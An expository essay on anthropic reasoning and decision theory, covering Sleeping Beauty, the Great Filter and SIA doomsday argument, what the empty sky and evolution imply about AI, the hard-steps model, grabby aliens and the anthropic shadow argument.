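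UDT also covers cases without uncertainty about who or where you are. In "counterfactual mugging", a very reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying seems pointless. But if Omega's predictions are always right, someone who would pay on heads gains $4,950 on average, so under UDT you should pay. This is hard to accept, and anyone who rejects it has a reason to be wary of UDT in other cases.

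An updateless AI can still learn, despite its name. In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and is scored on accuracy. Its best policy is to give red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 on the second. The AI chooses a response to each possible history of draws, and its responses match what an ordinary Bayesian would predict.

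UDT also gives a different answer about Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form by chance and soon vanish. An AI that uses UDT doesn't need to ask whether it is an ordinary mind or a Boltzmann brain, because if both run its algorithm on the same input, it is choosing for both. It can base its choice on what the ordinary minds can achieve, since the Boltzmann brains can achieve almost nothing.

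Dai acknowledged that the AI needs to estimate the mathematical consequences of its own output and that he had no method for this, only a placeholder he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He also acknowledged that he had no way to translate human wishes into precise preferences about whole worlds.

### What a coupon is worth

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked out in more detail how preferences affect the answer. His *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) starts from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. SSA gives one half if her reference class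 consists of her own awakenings, and SIA gives one third.

Armstrong leaves the choice between them open and asks for the highest price Beauty should pay for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. She can buy one every time she wakes. He assumes that she would make the same choice at both awakenings if the coin fell tails, and he uses only the coin's ordinary probability of one half.

At a price of *x*, Beauty loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails. If she wants as much money as possible for some cause, or cares about the total welfare of her copies, her expected result is ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*. This is positive when *x* is below two thirds of a pound, so she bets as if she accepted SIA. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies, the second purchase on tails doesn't increase the average. Her expected result is then ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, and she should pay no more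 than half a pound, as if she accepted SSA.

Selfish copies are trickier because the most they will pay depends on whom they count as themselves. Armstrong calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and supposes that on heads only one of them exists, with equal chances for each. If Sleeping Beauty identifies with her own body, a heads world that contains only Snow White doesn't matter to her, so she counts the loss on heads only half the time and will pay up to two thirds of a pound. If she identifies with whoever has a mind like hers, she cares about whichever woman wakes on heads, and the most she will pay falls to half a pound.

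| What Beauty cares about | Highest price | Bets as if she accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, or the total welfare of her copies | £2/3 | SIA |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 | SSA |
| Herself, identified by her body | £2/3 | SIA |
| Herself, identified by her psychology | £1/2 | SSA |

Armstrong takes the difference between the last two rows to show that selfishness is not a stable concept. Much of the trouble comes from the word "me", which refers to a different agent depending on which copy uses it. In *outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma*, a LessWrong contributor suggests imagining that each agent has a number tattooed on it and writing its preferences in terms of those numbers.

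Armstrong's approach also helps explain SSA's problem with reference classes. Suppose Beauty cares about the average welfare of everyone, including people outside the experiment. With no such people, her limit is 50 pence. With ten of them it is about 65 pence, and it approaches two thirds of a pound as their number grows. Enlarging a reference class changes SSA's probabilities in much the same way. But it is easier to see why the number of people you care about should affect your bets than why the size of a reference class should affect the chance that a coin fell heads.

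In the standard puzzle, Armstrong can justify these prices by asking what Beauty would have wanted on Sunday. In Bostrom's incubator case, where a machine creates people from nothing, nobody existed beforehand to make a plan. Armstrong therefore adds the principle that two problems with the same agents, choices, probabilities and consequences should get the same decision, however they arose. He needs a further principle for selfish agents, which is that they should decide alike in any two situations where the same joint decisions would bring each agent the same results. He admits that someone who considers only what their own choice causes could object to this, because it treats the copies' decisions as linked.

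All of this assumes identical copies. To deal with agents who differ, Armstrong defines a "self-confirming linking" as a restriction on two agents' joint decisions that comes true if both believe it. "We will decide alike" can be self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" can't be when the agents are identical, because they will reason from it in the same way and decide alike. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then does whatever has the best expected result. Armstrong regards this as a special case of UDT. He doesn't address how different agents should divide the gains from cooperating, which could be the hardest part in practice.

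Armstrong then returns to two older puzzles. In his version of the presumptuous philosopher, a small universe contains one such philosopher and a large universe contains a trillion trillion. If the philosophers care about total welfare, they should accept bets at a trillion trillion to one that they live in the large universe, because a win there would happen a trillion trillion times. A selfish philosopher cares about only one of those wins and bets at even odds. Under Armstrong's own classification, though, this is true only of the psychological kind of selfishness. A philosopher who identified with his body would bet like the altruist, so some of the presumption remains.

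For the doomsday argument, Armstrong compares two coupons. One pays £1 if an event that would save humanity occurs, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event of equal probability occurs. Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the second, because it might pay out in a world with a small population, where £1 adds more to the average. If the possible populations are 200 billion and 200 trillion and each event has a probability of one half, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much to them. They seem to be betting on doom, even though they think it no more likely than anyone else does. Someone who cares about total welfare, as many longtermists do, values the two coupons equally.

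Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence implies. This follows from his assumptions if it is a claim about how the person he describes should act. A defender of the doomsday argument could reply that the argument was about how likely extinction is, a question Armstrong deliberately doesn't answer.

### Has the problem only moved?

According to the LessWrong post *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011), Dai himself pointed out that UDT shifts the difficulty from probabilities to preferences. Some readers saw this as close to admitting defeat, because they had wanted to know what they would see next and UDT had them decide how much they cared about each copy of themselves.

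A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* asked what you should do if you know that someone will torture you in an hour. Should you spend the hour making as many copies of yourself as possible, who will not suffer, so that you can expect to be one of them? UDT gives no answer until you decide how much the happy copies matter compared with the victim. Most of us have no settled view about that. We dread the pain, and it isn't clear how to turn dread into a preference about whole worlds.

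The best reply is that we would face these questions even with a theory of probability. Armstrong points out that choosing SSA or SIA doesn't tell Beauty what to do. She also needs to know whether to treat her copies' decisions as linked to her own, and whether she cares what happens to them. Someone who uses SSA and treats the decisions as linked will generally act like someone who uses SIA and considers only what their own choice causes, so you can't infer a person's probabilities from their bets. In a thread about the *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, a commenter described the remaining task as choosing the right game to represent each puzzle. That still takes work, but people can at least see which assumption they disagree about.

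This reply is less convincing where the question looks factual. If you went through many copying experiments, you would remember a particular run of results, and it is strange that your values should determine which run to expect. The LessWrong post *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* gives a partial answer. It describes a game in which SSA and SIA recommend different choices, and which you can play repeatedly without losing your memory. An agent using UDT begins by valuing its copies according to the average of the two rules. Over time, each copy comes to act on whichever rule makes its memories more likely. From the inside, this looks like learning which rule is true. But it happens only because the agent initially decided to value its copies in that way, so the theory still depends on values.

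Other people think the updateless approach gives up on beliefs too quickly. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), a LessWrong contributor defends combining anthropic updates with evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges an action by what you would expect if you learned you had taken it. This combination goes wrong in the green room. The contributor argues that SIA, and SSA with a very broad reference class, have independent support as rules for belief, and that getting poor results when you combine them with a particular decision theory doesn't refute them. The marble game supports this, since 90% is an accurate belief there whatever the players ought to do. The contributor is also puzzled by how confident people are about these topics, and admits to having been overconfident too.

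A commenter on the same post replied that an agent would still want to make itself updateless if it expected its future self to act against its present preferences. Most agents might therefore eventually descend from agents that had made this change. This prediction about which minds will exist doesn't show that their way of reasoning is correct.

Armstrong keeps the ordinary probabilities and changes how agents decide, whereas *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) keeps a familiar decision theory and changes the probabilities. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action only by what it causes, and so ignores what copies of the agent will do. The paper explores whether a CDT agent could still follow the plan that looks best beforehand if it had different beliefs about where it is. These beliefs can also cover the agent's future actions.

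This work has not produced a breakthrough. Twelve years after *The Anthropic Trilemma*, someone asked the commenter who gave the torture example how the puzzle looked now. The commenter, who had been thinking about copying since 1997, knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on the puzzle. People on LessWrong still discuss the subject, and they linked to *Towards a New Decision Theory* in November 2025 and March 2026.

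*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an EA Forum post, tries to make the updateless recommendations easier to accept by presenting them as something like cooperating with your past self, rather than as a strange theory of rational choice. This fits the green room well, because you made a sensible plan before the experiment and only have to stick to it. It fits the doomsday argument less well, because none of us existed before we learned our place in history, so we have no past self whose plan we could keep.

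## What do the empty sky and our own evolution say about AI?

Two observations look like evidence about AI. Astronomers see no sign of other intelligence, although a powerful AI that spread through space should be visible from far away. Evolution produced intelligent animals without foresight, which suggests that engineers with foresight could produce intelligent machines. Observation selection effects complicate both inferences, because we would not be here if another intelligence had taken over Earth long ago, and we would find that evolution had produced intelligence however unlikely that was.

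### Is the filter ahead of us?

Robin Hanson named the Great Filter in 1998. *The Great Filter*, a scholarly review of the idea, calls the filter "early" if it lies behind us and "late" if it lies ahead. If it is late, civilisations like ours may be common, but nearly all of them fail to spread through space.

In *SIA doomsday* (2010), Katja Grace argued that SIA implies a large part of the filter is ahead of us. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose you initially consider two hypotheses equally likely.

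| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that reach our stage | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 |
| Civilisations at our stage that go on to expand | all | 1 in 100 million |
| Planets that produce an expanding civilisation | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Civilisations at our stage per billion planets | 1 | 100 million |
| Odds under SIA | 1 | 100 million |

We cannot tell which hypothesis is true by looking at the sky, because both predict the same small number of expanding civilisations. But the late filter leaves 100 million times as many civilisations in our position, so SIA's weighting turns even odds into 100 million to one in favour of the late filter. Someone who initially gave the late filter one chance in a thousand would end up favouring it by about 100,000 to one.

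Hanson had used this style of reasoning in 1998 to escape the doomsday argument, so it was awkward for him that it now implied a kind of doom. In *Beware future filters*, on Overcoming Bias, he called Grace's insight "important if depressing". He also showed that our prospects are poor even if little of the filter remains ahead of us. If the whole filter stops all but one star in 10^20, and a tenth of it, measured by the exponent, still lies ahead, our chance of starting a visible wave of colonisation is one in 10^2, or 1%.

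"Doom" here doesn't have to mean extinction. Grace's argument counts against our spreading visibly through space, whereas the Carter–Leslie argument counts against there being very many humans. Humanity could stay at home for a billion years and still fit Grace's conclusion. Hanson's alternative to dying out is that we always stop anyone who tries to leave.

Stuart Armstrong accepted the argument when Grace first described it to him, but then changed his mind. In *SIA won't doom you*, he objected that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so we are not in the same position as civilisations that arose much earlier or later. This is true, but it doesn't seem to weaken the argument much, because even if you count only the civilisations that reach our stage at about our date, there are far more of them when the filter is late. Another critic published an objection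 in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* but later withdrew it, having decided that the argument works.

SIA favours more civilisations only up to the largest number compatible with an empty sky. If civilisations like ours were extremely common, some would have arisen close to us, and one of those would probably have expanded by now. Carl Shulman, who has written about these questions with Nick Bostrom, endorsed roughly this answer in a comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. He thought it held for SIA, and for Armstrong's anthropic decision theory if you care about total welfare. So replacing anthropic probabilities with decisions doesn't remove the late filter if your preferences make you bet like a follower of SIA.

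Grace went further in her honours thesis. In her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, she argues that we should expect larger future filters whether we use SIA, SSA or full non-indexical conditioning, a rule that weights each world by the chance that anyone in it has exactly your experiences. SSA supports this conclusion for a different reason. If your reference class includes people later than us, a filter between us and them makes us a larger share of the class, which is the doomsday argument again. Grace concludes that we should raise our estimate of future filters before philosophers settle the dispute. The agreement depends on who is in SSA's reference class, which matters a great deal for AI.

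### Would a hostile AI leave the sky empty?

If something ahead of us stops almost every civilisation, AI is an obvious candidate, and Bostrom listed it as one in a 2008 article about the search for life on Mars. But the filter has to prevent *visible expansion*, and an AI that killed its makers would probably go on to expand. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and space has a lot of both.

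Grace worked out the consequences in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. Suppose we are about to create an AI that reshapes everything within its reach. Our star will then have passed the whole filter, even though we will be dead. Nobody else nearby can have got this far, or their AI would already have reshaped our part of the universe. So this scenario belongs in the early-filter column of the table, and SIA counts against it by the same factor of 100 million. Grace thinks the filter makes us less likely to colonise space peacefully, and an unfriendly AI less likely to do it "horribly".

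SSA's answer depends on the reference class. If your class includes AIs, a future full of them would make your own position improbably early, so SSA implies that such a future is very unlikely. If the class excludes AIs, an AI that replaces humanity keeps the number of humans small, and SSA makes that scenario more likely. Whether to expect an AI catastrophe would then depend, strangely, on whether an AI counts as the same sort of observer as you.

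You can make a more modest version of the argument without SIA. Gregory Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, notes that no alien AI has wiped us out and that we can't see one anywhere. If civilisations like ours were common and usually died by building such machines, we should expect to see the machines. Lewis concludes that unfriendly AI cannot be the *main* part of the filter. That seems right, but we can infer very little from it about our own danger. If we are the first civilisation to arise in this part of the universe, nobody else here has had the chance to build a hostile AI, and the sky would look just as empty even if building one were certain to kill us.

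Armstrong started from the same premise as Grace and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, his 2014 LessWrong post, argues that an AI could easily colonise the universe once built, so the filter must come before AI. If AI is easy to build, we may be about to build it, which leaves little room for a filter between us and AI, so the filter must be behind us. Armstrong leaves open whether AI is hard, while Grace is confident that the filter is ahead and infers that we won't produce an expanding AI. They differ over whether SIA's 100 million to one should outweigh ordinary evidence about how close we are to building such a machine.

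Commenters on Armstrong's post proposed explanations for the empty sky. One suggested that species tend to destroy themselves just before they develop AI, but acknowledged that this would require the destructive technology to come immediately before AI nearly every time, even though civilisations probably invent things in different orders. Others doubted that an AI would expand. Its makers might have restricted it to a fixed supply of resources, or it might aim to end all suffering and stop once it had destroyed life on its own planet. A friendly AI might decide that colonising space was not in its makers' interests.

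Any of these could happen to some civilisations, but a late filter has to stop nearly every civilisation. In the example above, only one in 100 million gets through. If AI killed 99% of civilisations and did not expand into space itself, but the other 1% of civilisations did, there would be a million times more expanding civilisations than in the example. The same objection applies to nuclear war and climate change, since a few civilisations would surely avoid them.

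Michael Garrett, an astrophysicist at the University of Manchester, nevertheless proposes AI as the filter. His paper, discussed in Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), argues that advanced AI could limit how long any technological civilisation lasts. His scenario avoids Grace's objection because the AIs die too. In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact with alien civilisations*, he imagines rival nations handing military power to competing AI systems, which fight a war that destroys both the biological civilisation and the AIs before either has settled a second planet. He estimates a typical technological civilisation lasts less than two centuries.

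A war like that would leave the sky empty, so Garrett's story is consistent. But it would have to happen to almost every species, despite differences in biology, politics and machines, and leave no AI that can rebuild each time. Garrett gives reasons to think such a war is possible. He would need much stronger ones to show it is nearly universal, and the empty sky isn't one of them, because an early filter explains it just as well.

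A different objection is that we might not see a fast-moving AI until it arrived. Suppose that expanding civilisations start at random places and times, and that space is not expanding. If they travel at half the speed of light, about 88% of those whose light has reached us would still be on their way here, so failing to see any would be good evidence that they are rare. If they travel at 99% of the speed of light, only about 3% would still be on their way, and we would expect an empty sky until shortly before they arrived. But we would still need to explain why nobody set out early enough to be here already, so this objection changes what we can infer from the empty sky without removing the filter.

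It is also unclear how to act on Grace's result if you accept it. A commenter on her thesis summary concluded that we should worry less about AI and more about risks that could be filters. Shulman pointed out in 2012 that this kind of response may be self-defeating. If nearly every civilisation fails, many of those that failed presumably also noticed the filter and tried to avoid it. A plan that would occur to any sensible species would already have failed many times. You would need a plan that you were confident almost no other civilisation had thought of.

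### Does the silence need a special explanation?

How much you can infer from the empty sky depends on what you expected to see. Suppose you start with a 20% probability that intelligent life is common and visible, 10% that it is common but hidden, 10% that it is common but always destroys itself, and 60% that it is rare. The empty sky eliminates the first possibility. The others keep their proportions, so self-destruction rises only from 10% to 12.5%. Applying SIA as well nearly eliminates the hypothesis that intelligence is rare, which raises the probability of self-destruction to nearly 50%.

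The philosopher Toby Ord, with Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the apparent absence of aliens should never have surprised us. People usually estimate the number of alien civilisations by multiplying best guesses for factors such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of planets where life begins. This hides how uncertain each guess is. Their toy example has nine factors and 100 billion stars. If each factor is exactly one tenth, the expected number of civilisations is 100, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If each factor could instead be anything between zero and one fifth, still averaging one tenth, the chance of an empty galaxy is more than one in five.

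Real scientific uncertainty is far greater than this. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, an essay by Mark Xu based on interviews with Shulman, notes that Sandberg and his co-authors put over 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty on how often life begins. After taking the empty sky into account, they found a 53% to 99.6% probability that we are alone in our galaxy and a 39% to 85% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. The ranges reflect different ways of representing what scientists know. If such a strong early filter was already plausible before we looked, the empty sky gives us little reason to expect a late one.

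Some people use the empty sky to dismiss worries about AI. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a LessWrong post, argues that unless we are unique, something must limit every civilisation's growth before it becomes visible, and that this contradicts the fear of machines with an unlimited appetite for resources. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the assumption that we are not unique. On the estimates in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, it is entirely possible that we are alone.

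A follower of SIA cannot take the same comfort. Theories on which life almost never begins contain very few observers like us, so SIA heavily penalises them, however plausible their chemistry. But Xu argues that anyone who accepts this reasoning should also apply it to simulated observers. An intergalactic civilisation could run vast numbers of simulations of people at our stage. Suppose it produces a trillion times as many simulated observers like us as the late-filter world has real ones. SIA then favours the world with expansion and simulations by a trillion to one, which far outweighs the late filter's advantage. On this view, SIA implies that we are probably living in a simulation, and it no longer implies that real civilisations usually fail.

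A reader replied that the news is still bad, but for a different reason. If you assume that we are not simulated, the simulated people drop out of the calculation and SIA again favours a late filter. If we are simulated, our simulation will probably end before we reach the stars, because simulating a whole galactic empire would take far more computing power than simulating its early history. The reply is persuasive about our own prospects. It also shows how unstable Grace's conclusion is, because the same rule that gives odds of 100 million to one in favour of a late filter leads to a very different picture of the universe if you add one assumption about computers.

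### What does evolution show about building minds?

In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec began comparing AI to heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people managed it, and animals likewise show that intelligence is possible. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued more formally that if evolution could produce human intelligence by mechanical means, as it did, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

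Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identified a gap in this argument. There might be a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human brains, with human-level intelligence developing on most planets with life. Or workable designs for intelligence might be so rare that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Our existence is consistent with both possibilities, as Bostrom had pointed out in *Anthropic Bias*, so it doesn't by itself show that intelligence is easy to evolve, let alone build.

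SIA removes this problem almost immediately. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are many more observers like us, so SIA favours easy intelligence by a factor of up to 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom remark that this supports easy evolution on almost a priori grounds, which some people will find objectionable. SSA, with a reference class of evolved civilisations, initially favours neither hypothesis, provided that the universe is big enough to contain some civilisations either way. You then have to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine.

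Even if intelligence evolves easily, replicating the process might take too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate the relevant part of natural selection. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, or 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons, and adding other animals raises the total to perhaps 10^25. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16.

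Engineers could greatly reduce this effort. Much of natural selection acts on traits like immune systems, lethal mutations keep recurring, and evolution often gets stuck where a person would notice the problem. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether engineers would reduce the effort by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Engineers might also not need to simulate evolution at all, but that is a claim about human ingenuity and doesn't follow from our having evolved.

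### Hard steps and clever octopuses

The timing of our evolution is one kind of evidence that remains useful after accounting for the selection effect. Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that life on Earth had to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Most planets never complete them all, but observers arise only on the ones that do.

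Suppose there is one hard step. Its chance of happening is about the same in any million years, and very small. If it happens at all before the planet becomes uninhabitable, it is equally likely to have happened at any point in the available time. With *n* hard steps in a row and *T* years available:

- chance of completing all the steps in time: proportional to *T* to the power *n*
- average gap between successful steps, and between the last one and the end: *T* ÷ (*n* + 1)

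Surprisingly, the average gap doesn't depend on how hard the steps are. On planets where both happen before habitability ends, a step that normally takes a trillion years takes as long, on average, as one that normally takes a quadrillion. Earth has been habitable for perhaps four and a half billion years and has about one billion left. If that last billion is a typical gap, there were four or five hard steps.

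You can use the same model to ask whether intelligence was the hard part. Our line separated from that of chimpanzees about six million years ago. If getting from their level to ours were a hard step, it could have happened at any time in the following billion years or so, and the chance of it happening in the first six million would be only about 0.6%, so a hard step that recent is unlikely. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, when about 1,600 million years were left. A single hard step since then would not be surprising, because it had a 37.5% chance of coming this early. Five would be, because the chance of all five coming this early is 0.375 to the fifth power, or 0.7%. The timing therefore counts against a long series of unlikely steps between early animals and humans, though it can't rule out a single very unlikely step.

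Convergent evolution provides another kind of evidence, because our existence required our own ancestors to become intelligent but didn't require octopuses to. The last common ancestor of octopuses, crows, elephants and people was something like a flatworm, and several of its descendants became clever independently. In slides on this subject, Shulman describes three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. There may instead be a hard step between an octopus, crow or chimpanzee and a human. Or the flatworm-like ancestor may, by a lucky accident, have had an unusually good design for a nervous system, which all its descendants inherited.

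The last possibility is hard to test with animals from Earth, because they all share that ancestor. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs raises a similar worry. Some fairly old data on brain size suggest that animals didn't become much more intelligent for well over 100 million years before it struck, but began to soon afterwards. If our intelligence depended on that asteroid, then crows and elephants benefited from the same luck and are weaker evidence than they seem. Octopuses are better evidence, since a disaster on land would not obviously have affected them in the same way.

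Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, if you reject SIA, the record is consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. But the record eliminates many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, so our evolution should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is possible. This conclusion seems fair because it doesn't require anyone to accept odds of 10^1000 to one, though it supports AI less strongly than Moravec wanted.

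### Early arrivals

Hanson and three co-authors combined the hard-steps model with the empty sky in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They first ask why we appeared so early. Many small stars will burn for trillions of years, and in the hard-steps model, a planet's chance of producing advanced life rises steeply with its lifetime. With six hard steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. We would therefore expect nearly all advanced life to appear long after today.

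Hanson and his colleagues answer that the universe is filling up. "Grabby" civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, change whatever they occupy and prevent anyone new from evolving there, so species like ours can only appear before the universe is full. They estimate the model's three quantities from the history of life on Earth, when we appeared and the absence of grabby civilisations from our sky. They calculate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

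This undermines the idea that an empty sky means nobody expands. If expansion is fast, we mostly can't see the civilisations that have done it, and an AI that killed its makers could itself be a grabby civilisation. But the model also makes an anthropic assumption. Our early date is puzzling only if you treat us as a random draw from civilisations across all time, as you would under SSA with that reference class. Under SIA, only the number of observers with our evidence, including our date, matters. The number who come later makes no difference, so our earliness doesn't need grabby aliens to explain it.

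*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a post on the EA Forum, ran the model under different anthropic assumptions. The world that fitted best under both SIA and one version of SSA had five hard steps, each taking 75 billion years on average, and about 2.5% of civilisations like ours became grabby. Those odds are poor, but far better than one in 100 million. The difference comes from what the model allows to exist without our seeing it, and it shows that adding astronomical detail can make SIA's implications much less pessimistic. In a comment, Shulman repeated his view that the SIA doomsday argument undermines itself.

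All of this assumes that there were hard steps, but biologists have disagreed about whether there were. In 2020 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and the biologist Michael Bonsall analysed the dates of several major transitions, including the origin of life and of complex cells. They found that such transitions would probably take, on average, longer than the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They acknowledged that a different model might explain the long delays without rare accidents.

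Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright offered such an explanation in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They suggest that complex life couldn't evolve until conditions on Earth allowed it. Animals need oxygen, for example, which took billions of years to build up in the atmosphere. Once conditions were right, the next step may have come fairly quickly. A transition that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or the first species to succeed may have prevented others from doing the same. If they are right, when we evolved depended on the chemistry of the Earth's surface, and there may have been no hard steps. Intelligent life could then be much more common than Carter thought. They have weakened the best argument for hard steps, though they haven't shown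 that every step was easy.

### From evolution to forecasts

Evolution also appeared in one of effective altruism's most influential forecasts of AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report estimating when people could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological comparisons to estimate how much computation this might take. The highest estimate came from the "evolution anchor", the total computation performed by animals' nervous systems over the history of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 operations. She gave this anchor a weight of 10%.

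The selection effect means this figure may not be the upper limit it appears to be, even though evolution managed with that much computation. If evolution amounted to a search of this size on each of a trillion planets and produced human-level intelligence on only one, a reliable search would need about a trillion times as much computation, or 10^53 operations. Forecasts of this kind have mostly left the problem out. The omission probably made little difference to Cotra's central estimate, which gave most weight to comparisons that implied less computation, such as training a neural network about as powerful as a human brain. It would matter more to someone who treated the evolution anchor as a guarantee that the amount evolution used would be enough.

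Engineers have since made the argument much less important. By 2026 they had built systems that could do long, difficult professional work in programming and mathematics, using many orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor. The performance of these systems is the best evidence of whether machines can match people at such work. The evolutionary history of flatworms adds little to it, and an argument from our own existence adds even less.

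The success of today's AI systems doesn't settle how often microbial life evolves into intelligent life. These systems learned largely from text that people wrote, so they started with the results of evolution and human culture. Their success shows that engineers can get from there to very capable machines with surprisingly simple methods.

Armstrong offers a choice between an early filter and hard AI. The easier AI proves to be, the more reason there is to think the filter is behind us or that AIs don't expand. Someone who accepts SIA but still expects a late filter has to suppose that something will intervene soon, or that we live in a simulation. Ordinary evidence that nothing is about to intervene would have to be extremely strong to overcome odds of 100 million to one, and it is hard to imagine having such evidence before an AI left the solar system.

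## Does humanity's survival so far hide the danger?

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years without an asteroid, a volcano or a war wiping it out. According to the anthropic shadow argument, which is appealing but subtly mistaken, this record shouldn't reassure us, because nobody would be here to notice if humanity had died out.

### The 2010 model

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) start with one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, during some stretch of the past. Let *P* be the chance that it happens and *Q* the chance that humanity survives if it does. Then, by Bayes' theorem:

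- chance that survivors find the catastrophe in their past = *PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Their example sets the chance of an eruption, *P*, at 0.5 and the chance that people survive one, *Q*, at 0.1. Of 2,000 planets like ours, the volcano would erupt on 1,000, and people would survive on 100 of those. That leaves 1,100 planets with people, of which 100, or about 9%, have had an eruption. The real chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. If only 1% of civilisations survived an eruption, the real chance would be about 50 times as high as the survivors' figure. If nobody can survive a catastrophe, no survivors will find one in their past, however common it is. For such events, "Anthropic Shadow" concludes, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

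The arithmetic is right. The disputed step is the one from what survivors typically find to what they should believe about the danger.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the bias would affect our estimates of a hazard if it could have destroyed us or our ancestors, we are unsure how common it is, and we know about it mainly from traces on Earth. For example, we will never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because we would not be here to look for it. In their view, we can't infer anything from the missing crater about how many such asteroids there are. Telescopes are a better guide, since the number of asteroids we can see in space doesn't depend on whether one has hit the Earth.

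Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom also criticised a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays with far more energy than any accelerator could produce have been striking the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years. If such collisions could destroy a planet or make empty space collapse, they should have done so by now. The three critics replied that this "should provide us no comfort", because nobody could have survived to see it happen.

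They preferred the method in the 2005 paper by Bostrom and Max Tegmark, which uses the date when the Earth formed. If some disaster regularly sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early enough to produce life before it struck. The Earth formed fairly late, so such disasters must be rare. The paper calculated that their probability is less than one in a billion per year.

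The 2010 paper mentions AI only as an example of a risk that people create. It notes that the distant past generally tells us little about such risks, and it doesn't claim that the anthropic shadow makes AI look safer than it is.

### The collider and the Cold War

People were already reasoning like this before the paper came out. In September 2008 the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, broke down soon after its operators switched it on. Some people had feared that it would create a black hole or otherwise destroy the Earth. Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, reported that many commenters had offered an anthropic explanation for the breakdown, which was that we wouldn't be here if the machine had worked. He called this "somewhat premature", but asked readers how many failures it would take to convince them.

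One reader worked out an answer, starting from odds of a billion to one against the collider being deadly. A harmless collider might still fail on one attempt in five because the equipment is so delicate, but if the collider is deadly, everyone who is alive to check will have seen it fail every time. Each failure is therefore five times as likely if the collider is deadly, and thirteen failures multiply the odds by 1.2 billion. After the thirteenth, you should think it slightly more likely than not that the collider would destroy the world.

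A deadly collider could even seem useful, because if you promised to switch it on after any major terrorist attack, everyone left alive would live in a world where no such attack had happened. Another commenter compared this plan to shooting yourself in the head whenever somebody steps on your foot.

A deeper objection came up in the discussion of *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, a follow-up post. To treat failures as evidence of danger, you have to assume that your own survival is no evidence about whether the collider is deadly. But by Bayes' theorem, if surviving is no evidence about a danger, the danger doesn't affect your chance of surviving, and you have no reason to avoid it. The reply was that the probabilities you use to predict your experiences need not be the ones you use to make decisions. If so, thirteen failures wouldn't by themselves give you a reason to leave the machine off.

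The Cold War version has more practical importance. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow will say that we can't take comfort from their avoiding it, because even if 99% of possible worlds had ended in the 1960s, we would still find ourselves in one that survived.

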